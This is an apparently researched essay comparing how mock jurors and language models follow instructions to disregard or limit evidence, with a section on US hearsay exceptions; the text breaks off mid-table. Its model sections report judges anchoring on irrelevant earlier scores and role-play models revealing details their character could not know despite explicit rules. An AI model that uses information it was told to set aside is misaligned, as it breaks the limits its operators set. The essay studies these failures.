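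Jurors convicted most often, 75% of the time, when they heard that the defendant had a previous conviction for the same crime. The rate was 60% when the previous conviction was for perjury, 52.5% when it was for a different crime, and 42.5% when they heard of no record. Of the jurors who learned about a record, 56% said it made them think the defendant was more likely to be guilty, although the judge had told them not to use it that way.

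The jurors' ratings of the defendant's credibility did not differ reliably between the groups. His average was about 3.4 out of 10, against about 7.4 for the other witnesses, so his record may not have been able to lower it much further. With only 40 people in each group, Wissler and Saks could also easily have missed a modest change. The average was lowest after a perjury conviction, consistent with the law's assumptions. The experiment is good evidence that jurors used the record in a forbidden way, but because no group heard the record without the instruction, it can't show whether the instruction reduced that use.

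Most other experiments have had similar results. David Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013) briefly summarizes 33 published mock-jury studies. Going by his summaries, jurors were told to disregard something in 22 of them, and in more than half of these they complied at least partly or under some conditions. In seven, jurors were told to use a past conviction or similar evidence only for a limited purpose, and the instruction failed or backfired in all seven. In the remaining four, jurors were told to consider each of several charges separately, and the instruction had some effect in two. Eichhorn also reports that Cox and Tanford found jurors in civil trials more willing to disregard evidence than to limit its use.

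The instruction failed in all seven studies, but four of those failures can be discounted. Sklansky points out that three of the studies, including the one by Wissler and Saks, had no group that heard the evidence without an instruction. In a fourth, the judge told jurors to use the record only to help identify the robber. Jurors could have obeyed this instruction and still reasoned that a man who had robbed before was probably the robber.

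It is also unclear how much a criminal record sways jurors in the first place. Engel and colleagues expected a strong effect and tested five versions, varying who mentioned the record and how closely the earlier crime resembled the new one. No version significantly raised the rate of guilty verdicts. Their participants heard twelve other pieces of evidence, while those in the Boston experiment read a two-page summary, in which the record may have stood out more.

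### Why an instruction might fail

Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, which make different predictions about which instructions should work.

Reactance is the urge to reassert a threatened freedom. On this account, jurors want to use evidence more once a judge forbids it, so a forceful instruction should work less well than a mild one. Wolf and Montgomery (1977) found this pattern, but the objection in their trial was so odd that Sklansky doubts the result applies to sensible objections. In a 2008 experiment on his list, by contrast, jurors followed an elaborate instruction and ignored a minimal one.

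Thought suppression can fail because a person who tries not to think of something has to keep checking for it, which brings it back to mind. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this an ironic process. The effect should be worst when jurors are tired or overloaded, and Sandberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under a heavier mental load responded more to inadmissible evidence. Wegner's account also implies that asking jurors to try harder could backfire, but in the wiretap experiments the instruction that asked for extra effort worked at least as well as the plain one. Sklansky argues that jurors can leave an item out of their reasoning without forgetting it, just as judges routinely set aside facts that a legal rule makes irrelevant.

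Belief perseverance means that an impression remains after the evidence that created it has been discredited. A juror may decide that the defendant is dishonest because of a rumour, learn that the rumour is false, and still think him dishonest. This predicts that information jurors have rejected will still affect their other judgements. Eichhorn describes experiments by Saunders, Vidmar and Hewitt that fit this prediction quite well. Mock jurors could sometimes discount an eyewitness whom the other side had discredited, but the testimony could still affect how they saw the rest of the evidence.

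The story model, developed by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, gives a fuller account of how this could happen. Jurors fit the evidence into a narrative and then interpret each piece in light of that narrative. A juror who knows that the defendant is a burglar may find a blurry photograph of him more convincing, and then forget why it seemed so clear. The model predicts that evidence supporting many inferences will be the hardest to remove from the narrative. In an experiment by Hans and Doob, which Wissler and Saks describe, mock juries that knew of the defendant's record judged the other evidence against him to be stronger. But Sklansky notes that jurors must revise their stories throughout a trial as new evidence arrives, so the model does not imply that they can never remove a piece of evidence.

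If jurors interpret evidence as they hear it, a limiting instruction should work better before the evidence than after it. *The Influence of Limiting Instructions on Processing and Judgments* (2006) tested this with 108 mock jurors in a simulated murder trial that included gruesome photographs. Jurors who heard the instruction early convicted significantly less often than those who heard it late or not at all. But the photographs had not biased the verdicts, so the early instruction must have lowered convictions in some way other than by preventing bias from the photographs. The jurors who received it did interpret the evidence in the defendant's favour.

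### Doubting the bad evidence or all of it

A lower conviction rate may reflect selective discounting, where jurors trust bad evidence less but good evidence as much as before, or only general scepticism, where they trust all evidence less.

An experiment needs good evidence as well as bad to show whether a warning helps jurors tell the two apart or only makes them acquit more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mock jurors convict 80% of the time when a suspect confesses freely and 70% of the time when he confesses after sixteen hours of threats. A warning about false confessions then cuts the second figure to 50%. If the first stays at 80%, the warning has helped jurors tell the confessions apart, and the gap has grown from 10 points to 30. If the first falls to 60%, the gap is still 10 points, and jurors are only acquitting more people. A researcher who tested only the coerced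 confession would see the same 20-point drop in both cases and might call both a success.

Several experiments, including the one with the early instruction about photographs, show hints of general scepticism. Sandberg and colleagues tested a package of additions to the judge's instruction. Jurors promised to disregard inadmissible evidence, advised future jurors on how to do so, heard why the old conviction was inadmissible, and read the defence lawyer's suggestion that prosecutors had mentioned it because their case was weak. Of these jurors, 37.2% convicted, compared with 43.5% of those who had never heard about the old conviction. The lawyer's suggestion gave jurors a reason to doubt the whole prosecution, so the package may have done more than cancel the effect of the old conviction. However, a gap of this size could easily be chance. Even the difference between the package and the ordinary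 instruction, which Sandberg and colleagues treat as a success, was significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction.

Engel and colleagues found a similar result with criminal records. Hearing about the record had not raised the conviction rate, but jurors who heard about it and were also instructed to make an effort convicted about 40% of the time, compared with 56% for jurors who heard nothing about a record. This difference, too, was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Jurors in these experiments may also have overcorrected for the one item while judging the rest of the evidence normally.

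Defence evidence is a useful test of whether jurors obey instructions to disregard evidence, because jurors who disregard it should convict more often. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) found that mock jurors followed an instruction to disregard inadmissible prosecution evidence but not one to disregard inadmissible defence evidence. The jurors may have been giving the defendant the benefit of the doubt in both cases, and appeared to obey only when the instruction favoured him.

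### Sklansky's defence of instructions

Sklansky argues that evidentiary instructions "probably do work, although imperfectly". He thinks lawyers and psychologists have confused working perfectly with working at all. He compares an experiment in which no group receives the evidence without an instruction to a drug trial that compares treated patients only with people who were never ill. He adds that many mock jurors never deliberate, that some instructions in the experiments made little sense, and that researchers often treat a statistically insignificant effect as no effect. He also suspects that psychologists are more likely to publish results that embarrass the courts.

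Sklansky has a point about how people report the evidence. An early British study found that an instruction completely removed the effect of a previous conviction, but later writers often described its results as mixed or negative. *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*, a Temple Law School article adapted from a legal brief, quotes Sklansky as saying that instructions do not work, although he states that view only to reject it. The article also relies on the same passage from Steblay and colleagues that Sklansky uses. That passage supports both the lawyers' claim that instructions fail to eliminate the influence of a piece of evidence and Sklansky's claim that they reduce it.

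The results mostly support Sklansky's modest claim for instructions to disregard, since even the recorded confession had less influence when jurors were told to disregard it. But he also proposes the stricter test of whether the remaining errors add appreciably to the ordinary imperfections of a jury trial. In the wiretap experiment, jurors given a plain instruction returned about 26 more convictions per hundred than jurors who never heard the recording. That is a large addition, though these jurors did not deliberate.

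Deliberation might help jurors follow limiting instructions. Studies that compared jurors who deliberated with jurors who did not found that those who deliberated followed instructions better, and jurors sometimes remind one another to set an item aside. But Steblay and colleagues had only four tests that measured verdicts after deliberation, and the Chicago jurors deliberated, avoided the subject of insurance and still awarded more. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that an instruction changed the verdicts of deliberating jurors but not their private beliefs about the case, which may be good enough for a court because it needs only the verdict.

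His case is weakest for limited-purpose instructions. Flaws in the experiments explain away some of the failures, but his list includes no clear example of an instruction getting jurors to use a past conviction only to judge credibility.

Legal training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Researchers have tested judges far less often than jurors, but in one series of experiments judges had trouble disregarding settlement demands, privileged conversations and a plaintiff's criminal convictions. They did ignore information that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer, and they ignored the outcome of a search when deciding whether there had been probable cause for it. In the other experiments, the inadmissible information influenced their decisions even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

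## Experiments on whether language models obey instructions to disregard

Researchers can test language models more cleanly than jurors. They can give one model the same case thousands of times, with and without the disputed item, with no memory carried between runs. They can also add a fourth group to the usual three, in which the model gets the instruction to disregard but never sees the item. Jury experiments usually lack this group because jurors would find it odd to be told to ignore a wiretap nobody has mentioned. Without it, researchers can mistake an instruction that changes how people judge everything for one that cancels the effect of a single item.

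### An earlier score that should not count

Companies use language models as judges to grade the work of other models. A judge may grade a text, send it back for revision and grade it again, with its first score still in the input. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether the old score affects the new one.

Eight judge models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In the first condition, the judge saw only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the second, the judge also saw a note that the text was a revision. In the third, the judge saw this note along with an attempt number and an earlier score. Each text was the same in all three conditions, and the researchers drew the earlier score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it was unrelated to the text's quality. They did not tell the judges that the score was random.

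The total effect is the average score in the third condition minus the average in the first.

| Judge | Change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
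| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The judges had not been told to ignore the earlier score, and a judge that took it for a real verdict had some reason to consider it, so the drop does not show disobedience. In the notation of the jury experiments, the change in score is *v*₁ − *v*₀, the effect that an instruction to disregard the earlier score would have to remove.

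### Adding a written warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues then tested a warning that told the judge to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, which "MUST NOT influence your judgment". They tried it on GPT-4.1 with one summarization task and ran each prompt 100 times with no metadata and 100 times with each of four earlier scores (1, 2, 3 and 3.9).

The metadata lowered the average score from 4.245 to 3.817 (−0.429) without the warning and from 4.500 to 4.043 (−0.457) with it. The warning therefore did not reduce the total effect, but it did stop GPT-4.1 from responding to the size of the earlier score. The increase in the new score for each extra point in the earlier one fell from about 0.27 to almost exactly zero.

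These two results are compatible because the metadata can affect the score in two ways. As a rough model, let *a* be the earlier score and *ā* the average of the four earlier scores, which is 2.475. Then

new score = *b* − *p* + *k*(*a* − *ā*),

where *b* is the score with no metadata, *p* is the average cost of having the metadata there at all, and *k* is the sensitivity to the earlier score's size. Averaged over the four earlier scores, the last term cancels out, so the total effect is −*p* whatever the value of *k*. The warning brought *k* down to zero and left *p* about where it was.

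On this model, without the warning, an earlier score of 1 lowered the text's score by about 0.82 points, and an earlier score of 3.9 lowered it by only about 0.05. With the warning, each lowered it by roughly 0.46, so the warning reduced the effect of the low earlier score but increased the effect of the high one.

The metadata may affect the judge's score whatever earlier score it gives, because it also shows that the text is a revision and that an earlier version fell short of the pass mark. A judge could ignore whether the earlier score was 1 or 3.9 and still mark the text down because it had already failed. A separate test on a piece of creative writing offers some support for this. Calling the piece a revision lowered GPT-4.1's average from 5.00 to 4.80, and the full metadata lowered it to 4.36, with almost no difference when the earlier score was changed. However, Kapetanovic and colleagues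 chose that piece because the effect on it was strong, and they did not test metadata containing an irrelevant number, so they cannot say which part of the metadata was responsible.

In the fourth group, which had no metadata to disregard, the warning raised GPT-4.1's score from 4.245 to 4.500. Without this group, as in the usual jury design, comparing 4.043 with 4.245 would have shown a residual influence of only −0.20. The warning would have seemed to remove more than half of the effect, when in fact it had made GPT-4.1's scoring more generous overall.

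The warning worked better in a second experiment, where GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into compliant, drifting and prohibited. The researchers took 219 messages that an earlier classifier had labelled correctly and attached a wrong label to each as the previous verdict. Without the warning, the wrong labels cut accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages that GPT-4.1 had got right without a label, 17 switched to the attached label. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong labels, and only 7 of 163 correct answers switched. When no labels were attached, GPT-4.1 got four fewer messages right with the warning than without it.

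The warning was less effective on another 222 messages that the earlier classifier had mislabeled. When GPT-4.1 was shown the wrong label, the share of messages it corrected fell by 10.4 points without the warning and by 7.2 points with it.

These tests are too small to show how well warnings work in general. The many runs on the summarization task give a precise result for GPT-4.1, but on only one text. The zero loss on the 219 messages is compatible with a true loss of about 5 points. Kapetanovic and colleagues did not try the warning on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose scores had moved the most, and GPT-4.1 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The two experiments also differ in too many ways to show why the warning worked better in one. They show that a warning can fail on one task and largely succeed on another with the same model, so a designer has to test it on the task where it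 will be used. When the judge does not need the metadata, leaving it out avoids the problem.

### Recognising a limit

A model may break a limit because it does not recognise what the limit covers, or it may understand the limit and use the restricted item anyway. A clearer explanation could fix the first problem but not the second.

One test of recognition is the hearsay task in *LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal reasoning tests. Each item describes a piece of evidence and what a party wants to prove with it, and the model classifies the evidence as hearsay or not. One of the five types of item, "not introduced to prove truth", covers statements used to prove something other than what they assert. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) gives an example in which a party wants to prove that Arthur knew English, and the evidence is that he told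 Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank. This isn't hearsay, because the statement shows that Arthur knew English whether or not Mary robbed the bank.

Sadowski and Chudziak tested eleven models on the task in December 2025, with a few solved examples in the prompt. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's "hearsay" labels that were correct with the share of actual hearsay it labeled. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84, GPT-5.2 82, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 70, o3 68 and GPT-5 Nano 47. A model that labeled everything hearsay would score about 61, which is well above GPT-5 Nano's score and not far below those of o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

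Later models did better, but their answers depended heavily on how the prompt explained the rule. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 on 64 of the items, 14 of which were non-truth uses. With no explanation, the three models got between 80% and 83% of all the items right. The researchers then tried three versions of a written explanation:

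| Version of the rule | Opus 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 11 of 14 |
| Revised to say that non-truth uses are narrow | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Revised again to separate the act of speaking from what the words report | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

With the last version of the rule, all three models got more than 90% of the full set right. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Zha and colleagues had looked at mistakes on the same items while revising the rule.

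The wording of the question matters too. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) turned 94 hearsay items into 5,638 questions, some of which suggest an answer or put the question in the negative. Across law, medicine, finance and robotics, they found that nine open-weight models could have good average accuracy and still almost never answer every version of a question correctly. This is a very strict standard, since a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 60 or so versions of a hearsay item right less than 5% of the time.

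Recognition is also easier with the hearsay items than it would be for an agent, because the items state what the evidence is supposed to prove. An agent reading a press release has to keep track of that itself.

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more everyday kind of limit. It pairs each of its 959 multiple-choice questions with a passage that is true but concerns the wrong year, place or thing. For instance, the question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015 while the passage gives the 2016 figure. The researchers asked six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters whether such passages applied to the question. The models correctly said no only 62% of the time, although every passage stated its own scope. They almost always recognised passages that did apply (100% of the correct ones, and 96% of those that made a false claim about the right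 year, place or thing), so they erred mostly by treating inapplicable passages as applicable.

### Recognising it and using it anyway

Models were much less likely to use a passage when they recognised that it did not apply, but some still did. Wang and colleagues looked at questions that a model could answer correctly with no passage. Adding a passage led the model to give the passage's wrong answer 66% of the time when it judged the passage applicable, and 20% of the time when it judged it inapplicable. OLMo 2 13B accounts for much of the 20%, and the average for the other five models is about 12%. The models made their judgements in separate runs, so a model that called a passage inapplicable when asked may not have noticed the problem while answering.

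Wang and colleagues then told the models to answer only from applicable passages, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to decline if no applicable passage was available. With only the inapplicable passage present, this cut the share of misled answers from 29.3% to 15.1%. Most of the improvement came from the models declining to answer, as instructed, which rose from 12% to 78%. But when they had only the correct passage, their accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. This looks more like general scepticism about the passages than selective discounting of inapplicable ones.

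Supplying the correct passage worked much better than the instruction. When the models received it alongside the inapplicable one, with no special instruction, they chose the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. Passages that made false claims about the right year or place still misled the models 21% of the time, even when the correct passage was present.

The gap between recognising a limit and keeping to it is wider in role-play, where a model speaks for a character who knows less than the model does. In one scene from *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that there is a mirror in the warehouse. A companion asks what they said. The model's input contains the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows, so a model that keeps to the limit should not mention the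 mirror.

To correct for lucky guesses, Zhang wrote a second version of each scene with a different object and place, then subtracted the share of replies that named the second version's details from the share that named the right ones. By this measure, eleven open-weight models used speech that the character could not understand at a rate of 67 points, and speech that the character could not hear at 72 points. Zhang also asked the models, out of character, what the character could perceive. In the scenes with speech the character could not understand, the rate was still 68 points when the models answered this question correctly. In one reply, the character complained "I can't understand a word they're saying" and then mentioned the parking lot described in that speech.

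Some of this may not be disobedience, because the input described what the character could perceive but did not always include an instruction to act on it, and readers of fiction often learn things the characters miss. But an explicit rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered the rate by just 20 points, from above 80%. The rule also made the models 9 points less likely to mention things the character was entitled to know.

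Newer proprietary models did far better. GPT-6 Sol stayed below 1 point in the main tests and Claude Opus 5.5 below 6. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the exception, at 26 points for speech in an unknown language, though this fell to 3 when it was set to reason longer. Some models kept to the limit only when the input had a particular format. When Zhang changed the system prompt, character description, data layout and question together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from about 0 to 13, while GPT-6 Sol stayed at 0.

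The most reliable remedy was to keep the forbidden details out of the input. Zhang replaced each event the character could not perceive with a description of what it could observe, such as someone putting something away. The average rate for the open-weight models fell from 61 points to zero, and they used permitted details as much as before. This method resembles the courts' practice of substituting narrower evidence, and it depends on an accurate record of who could perceive what.

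### A warning that gives a reason

Jurors discount evidence more readily when told that it is unreliable than when told only that it is forbidden. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested how language models respond to a warning that evidence is unreliable. The models acted as judges, checking whether answers about internet standards cited a document that was still in force. Each judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of an older standard and a newer one, and in some conditions also a line from a record of which standards had been replaced. The researchers had deleted half of the replacements from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as in force. The warning said, truthfully, that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements.

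| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | With the faulty record | With the record and the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The warning restored nearly all the lost catches for three of the four judges, although the improvement for Claude Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But false alarms also returned. The test included 48 older standards that newer ones had updated without replacing, and the record correctly listed these as in force. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of them from the texts alone, none with the record, and 8 with both the record and the warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 6, none and 6 under the same three conditions.

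Shah and colleagues suggest that the warned judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two case by case. That seems right, but it was reasonable for some false alarms to return. A judge warned that replacements are missing can't tell from the words "in force" whether one is missing in the case at hand.

This warning worked much better than the one about earlier scores, perhaps because it named a specific defect and the judge could check the record against the texts. It was also less demanding, since it did not forbid the judge to use the record. No experiment has yet compared a bare prohibition with a reason on the same items.

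Shah and colleagues also found a sign that a judge can detect a problem without acting on it properly. When they let judges report a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported one for 14 of the 24 errors, but it did not identify any of the 24 standards as replaced.

### Which jury mechanisms could apply

Jurors seem to use forbidden evidence partly because they want to reach the right verdict, and this explanation applies fairly well to models. Developers train models to give correct answers, so a model may come to use any information that usually helps, even without anything like a juror's sense of justice. If so, a credible reason to doubt an item should work better than a ban on using it. This prediction fits the results with the incomplete record.

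The story model may also apply. A judge that sees a low earlier score could read the rest of the text less favourably, as jurors who know about a defendant's criminal record may do with the other evidence. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that asking GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion step by step before scoring increased the shift on the summarization task from −0.429 to −0.633 and nearly doubled the sensitivity to the earlier score's size. The earlier score may have influenced the reasons GPT-4.1 gave for its grade, but the researchers did not test this directly.

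Belief perseverance is harder to apply to a single answer, because the disputed item is still in the input and can affect the answer without leaving a lingering impression. It could matter more in an agent that takes notes. The agent might write "the newer drug looks better" after reading a press release, discard the release as biased, and later rely on the note. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

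Reactance depends on resentment, and ironic thought suppression depends on unwanted thoughts, so neither has an evident counterpart in language models. Models might still imitate these effects because they learn from human writing. Evidence of this would be a forceful instruction working less well than a mild one, but none of these studies compared the two. Tiredness also can't carry over from one run to the next.

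Whether a model obeys an instruction can also depend on the layout of its input, a weakness that the jury research gives no reason to expect in people. In Zhang's experiments, Gemma 4 31B never revealed speech that its character could not hear when the scene data had one layout, but did so at a rate of 62 points when only the layout changed. Testing an instruction in one format therefore gives little assurance that it will work in another.

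## A hospital record: how hearsay exceptions separate claims within one document

In the experiments on models, leaving an item out worked more reliably than telling a model to ignore it. But many documents mix statements worth relying on with statements that are not, so someone has to separate them before leaving any out. US courts do this with the exceptions to the hearsay rule, and can admit one part of a sentence while excluding another.

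Suppose a woman arrives at an emergency room after a collision, and a nurse writes in her record: "Patient says a car hit her after running a red light. Left wrist fractured. Bystander says the driver was drunk." The woman sues the driver, and her lawyer offers the record as proof of everything in it. That use makes every statement in the record hearsay, because nobody made it while testifying at the trial. Each claim needs an exception, and *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)* lists most of the relevant ones under Rule 803. An exception only allows the jury to hear a statement as proof, and jurors may still disbelieve it.

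### Dividing the patient's sentence

The first sentence has two speakers, the patient and the nurse who wrote down what the patient said. Rule 805 allows hearsay within hearsay only if each layer qualifies for an exception. The official comment on the Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805*, a state rule with nearly the same wording, uses a nurse's note of a patient's words as its example of a record with two hearsay statements.

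The nurse's layer fits easily under Rule 803(6), which covers records that an organisation makes as a regular practice, at or near the time of the event, from information supplied by someone with knowledge. The drafters' notes, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), give several reasons why such records are unusually reliable: people check them systematically, keeping them regularly builds habits of precision, the business relies on them, and employees have a duty to get them right. The record is therefore good evidence that the patient said these words.

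The patient does not work for the hospital, so her statements in the record need a separate exception. Rule 803(4) covers statements made for, and reasonably pertinent to, medical diagnosis or treatment, including statements about the general cause of an injury. The drafters reasoned that patients have a strong motive to tell the truth to the people treating them, but they thought that statements about fault would not ordinarily qualify. In their example, the exception covers a patient's statement that a car struck him but not his statement that the car went through a red light.

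The exception therefore covers only the first half of the sentence, that a car hit the woman, and not the second half, about the colour of the light. The staff need to know that a car hit her because a car can cause injuries that a fall would not. They would treat her wrist the same way whatever colour the light was, so her wish to get better gives her no particular reason to be careful about the colour.

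Telling something to a medical professional does not by itself make the statement admissible either, as *United States v. Sharon Keegan* (2025) illustrates. The defendant, who said she had committed her crime under duress, described her husband's abuse to a psychologist her lawyer had hired as an expert witness. If the psychologist had repeated the account to a jury, the defendant could have avoided cross-examination. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the account. The defendant had given it to prepare a witness, and lacked the "selfish treatment motivation" of an ordinary patient. The psychologist's diagnosis matched one that a hospital physician had made three years earlier, but even an accurate diagnosis did not make the account behind it admissible.

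Another rule may still let the jury consider the woman's remark that the light was red. If she was still in shock from the crash when she spoke, Rule 803(2) might cover the remark as an excited utterance, because that exception covers any statement relating to the startling event. If she testifies that the light was green, the 2026 amendment could let the jury use her earlier remark as proof that it was red. Rule 803(4) does not cover the remark because her reason for being truthful with a nurse does not extend to the color of the light, but she may still have been right about it.

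### A careful record of a stranger's remark

"Left wrist fractured" is the simplest claim in the record. If the nurse copied it from the radiologist's report, both wrote it as part of their jobs, and Rule 803(6) covers both statements. The rule expressly includes opinions and diagnoses, so it applies even though the finding is partly a judgement about an X-ray.

Whether a court admits even a diagnosis depends on why someone wrote it down. The drafters' notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office edition describe two decisions on doctors' reports about people suing over injuries. One court excluded a report offered by the side that had commissioned it, and another admitted a report offered by the opposing side. The notes also discuss *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), in which a railway defended itself with a report its engineer had written after a collision at a crossing. The Supreme Court excluded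 the report because it was for use in litigation and was not needed to run the railway.

The bystander's sentence has two layers, like the patient's. The nurse had a duty to record it accurately, but the bystander had no duty to anyone and was not seeking treatment, so there is much less reason to trust the second layer. The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930). A motorcyclist died in a collision with a truck, and the truck's owners offered a policeman's report of the accident as evidence. The policeman had arrived afterwards and written down what people at the scene told him. It was unclear whether they had seen the crash or were repeating what others had said.

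New York had recently passed a broad law on business records, which said that a writer's lack of personal knowledge should affect only a record's weight. The court still excluded the report. It reasoned that the legislature had wanted to spare shopkeepers from calling every clerk who had sold an item on an account, which made sense because the clerks had a duty to report their sales accurately. People who volunteered information at the scene of an accident had no such duty. The New York Appellate Digest summarises a similar later decision, under which a police report can prove what the officer observed or what someone with a business duty told the officer.

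| Words in the record | The nurse's layer | The original speaker's layer | Usable as proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car hit her | Rule 803(6) | Rule 803(4) | Yes |
| The car ran a red light | Rule 803(6) | None of the usual ones | Only by another route |
| Left wrist fractured | Rule 803(6) | Rule 803(6) | Yes |
| The driver was drunk | Rule 803(6) | None of the usual ones | Only by another route |

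A numerical example shows why the nurse's care doesn't help with the last claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bystander would call the driver drunk 60% of the time if he was and 20% of the time if he was not. The nurse writes this down 98% of the time when a bystander says it and 1% of the time when nobody does. The record is then 98 times as likely to contain the accusation if the bystander made it as if the bystander did not. As evidence that the driver was drunk, its likelihood ratio is

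(0.98 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4) / (0.98 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) ≈ 2.9.

Even if the nurse recorded the bystander's words perfectly, this ratio would rise only to 3, the ratio for the words themselves. An agent that gives the whole record one score because it comes from a hospital may treat the bystander's guess as a hospital finding.

Rule 805 tests each layer of hearsay separately, so the whole chain can be poor evidence even when every layer rightly passes. If five people pass a claim along and each is 90% likely to get it right, the chance that all five did is 59%.

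Courts have applied the same reasoning to church records. In a 1924 Illinois case cited in the drafters' notes, a church record could prove that a baptism took place, with its date and place, but not the child's age, except that the child had been born by then. The priest knew about the baptism but had to take the parents' word for the birth date. The federal rule now allows such records to prove the birth date too. The drafters did not require the family to have a duty to report it, because they thought families had no motive to lie on such an occasion and were unlikely to give false information.

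### Official reports and textbooks

A claim about a red light can be easier to admit from a police report than from a hospital record. In *Baker v. Elcona Homes* (1978), a police officer inspected the scene of a collision, interviewed one of the drivers and concluded that a vehicle had apparently entered the intersection on red. No direct witness could say what colour the light was. A federal appeals court admitted the conclusion because the officer had investigated that question, which a nurse would have no reason to do.

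The relevant exception is Rule 803(8), which covers what a public office records about its own activities and what its staff observe under a legal duty to report. In civil cases, and against the government in criminal ones, it also covers factual findings from an authorised investigation. In *Beech Aircraft v. Rainey* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how far such findings extend. A Navy training plane had crashed, killing both pilots. Their spouses sued the manufacturer and blamed a loss of engine power, while the manufacturer blamed the pilots. A Navy investigator's report listed findings of fact and opinions in separate sections. Under opinions, the investigator wrote that the most probable cause was the pilots' failure to keep a proper distance from another plane.

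The spouses argued that an official report could prove facts but not opinions. The Court disagreed, partly because the two are hard to separate. For example, the investigator had listed as a fact that the engine was running at reduced power on impact, but had presumably inferred this from the wreckage. A judge can admit a conclusion if it rests on a factual investigation and is trustworthy, and may exclude any untrustworthy portion of the report, whether it is a narrow factual statement or a broad conclusion. The trial judge had admitted the statement of probable cause but struck most of a step-by-step reconstruction of the flight as "nothing but a possible scenario".

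For agents, this is a reason not to sort statements by how factual they sound. "The drug appears modestly better" sounds more like an opinion than "the drug reduced symptoms by 40%," but it may come from a much more careful analysis. The drafters suggested judging an investigation by its promptness, the investigator's skill, whether there was a hearing, and whether possible litigation gave anyone a motive to slant it. In a similar case, another judge excluded a Navy crash report because the investigator was inexperienced.

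*Beech Aircraft* also shows a danger in dividing documents. One of the spouses, a Navy flight instructor, had written the investigator a long letter arguing that the engine had failed. At trial, the manufacturer's lawyer got him to confirm two remarks from the letter that seemed to support pilot error. The judge then stopped the spouse's lawyer from asking whether the same letter blamed the engine. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake, because the jury could have concluded that he invented his theory later for the lawsuit. A retrieval system can create a similar distortion by fetching two sentences of a letter without the argument they belong to, so an agent that weighs claims separately still has to read them together.

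Textbooks raise a different problem. The drafters of Rule 803(18) worried that jurors would misunderstand or misapply a textbook without an expert to explain it. They had little doubt that such works were trustworthy, since their authors write for fellow professionals and risk their reputations if they are wrong. Under the rule, a statement in a treatise or periodical can serve as proof if an expert relies on it or is questioned about it, and if an expert or the judge recognises the publication as a reliable authority. A lawyer may then read the passage aloud, but the jury does not receive the book as an exhibit. Models may need a similar safeguard, because a model could misapply even the best available prescribing guideline, for example by using its adult dose for a child.

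### Questions to ask of a retrieved claim

Much of the trust behind these exceptions comes from a few circumstances, each of which can be turned into a question about a retrieved claim.

- **Motive to be accurate.** Would the speaker lose something by being wrong on this particular point, or gain from it?
- **Duty to report.** Was it the speaker's job to supply this information correctly, and did everyone who passed it on have the same duty?
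- **Direct observation.** Who saw or measured the thing, and how many people relayed it before it reached the page?
- **Routine checking.** Does anyone regularly check entries of this kind, or depend on them enough to notice mistakes?
- **Exposure to correction.** Could informed outsiders discover an error and make it public?

The answers will often differ within one document. For the press release about the arthritis drug, with a typical trial in mind, they might look like this:

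| | 600 people enrolled | The drug beat its rival | Some patients had liver damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Little to gain from a false number | Large gain from a favourable reading | Admitting it may cost sales |
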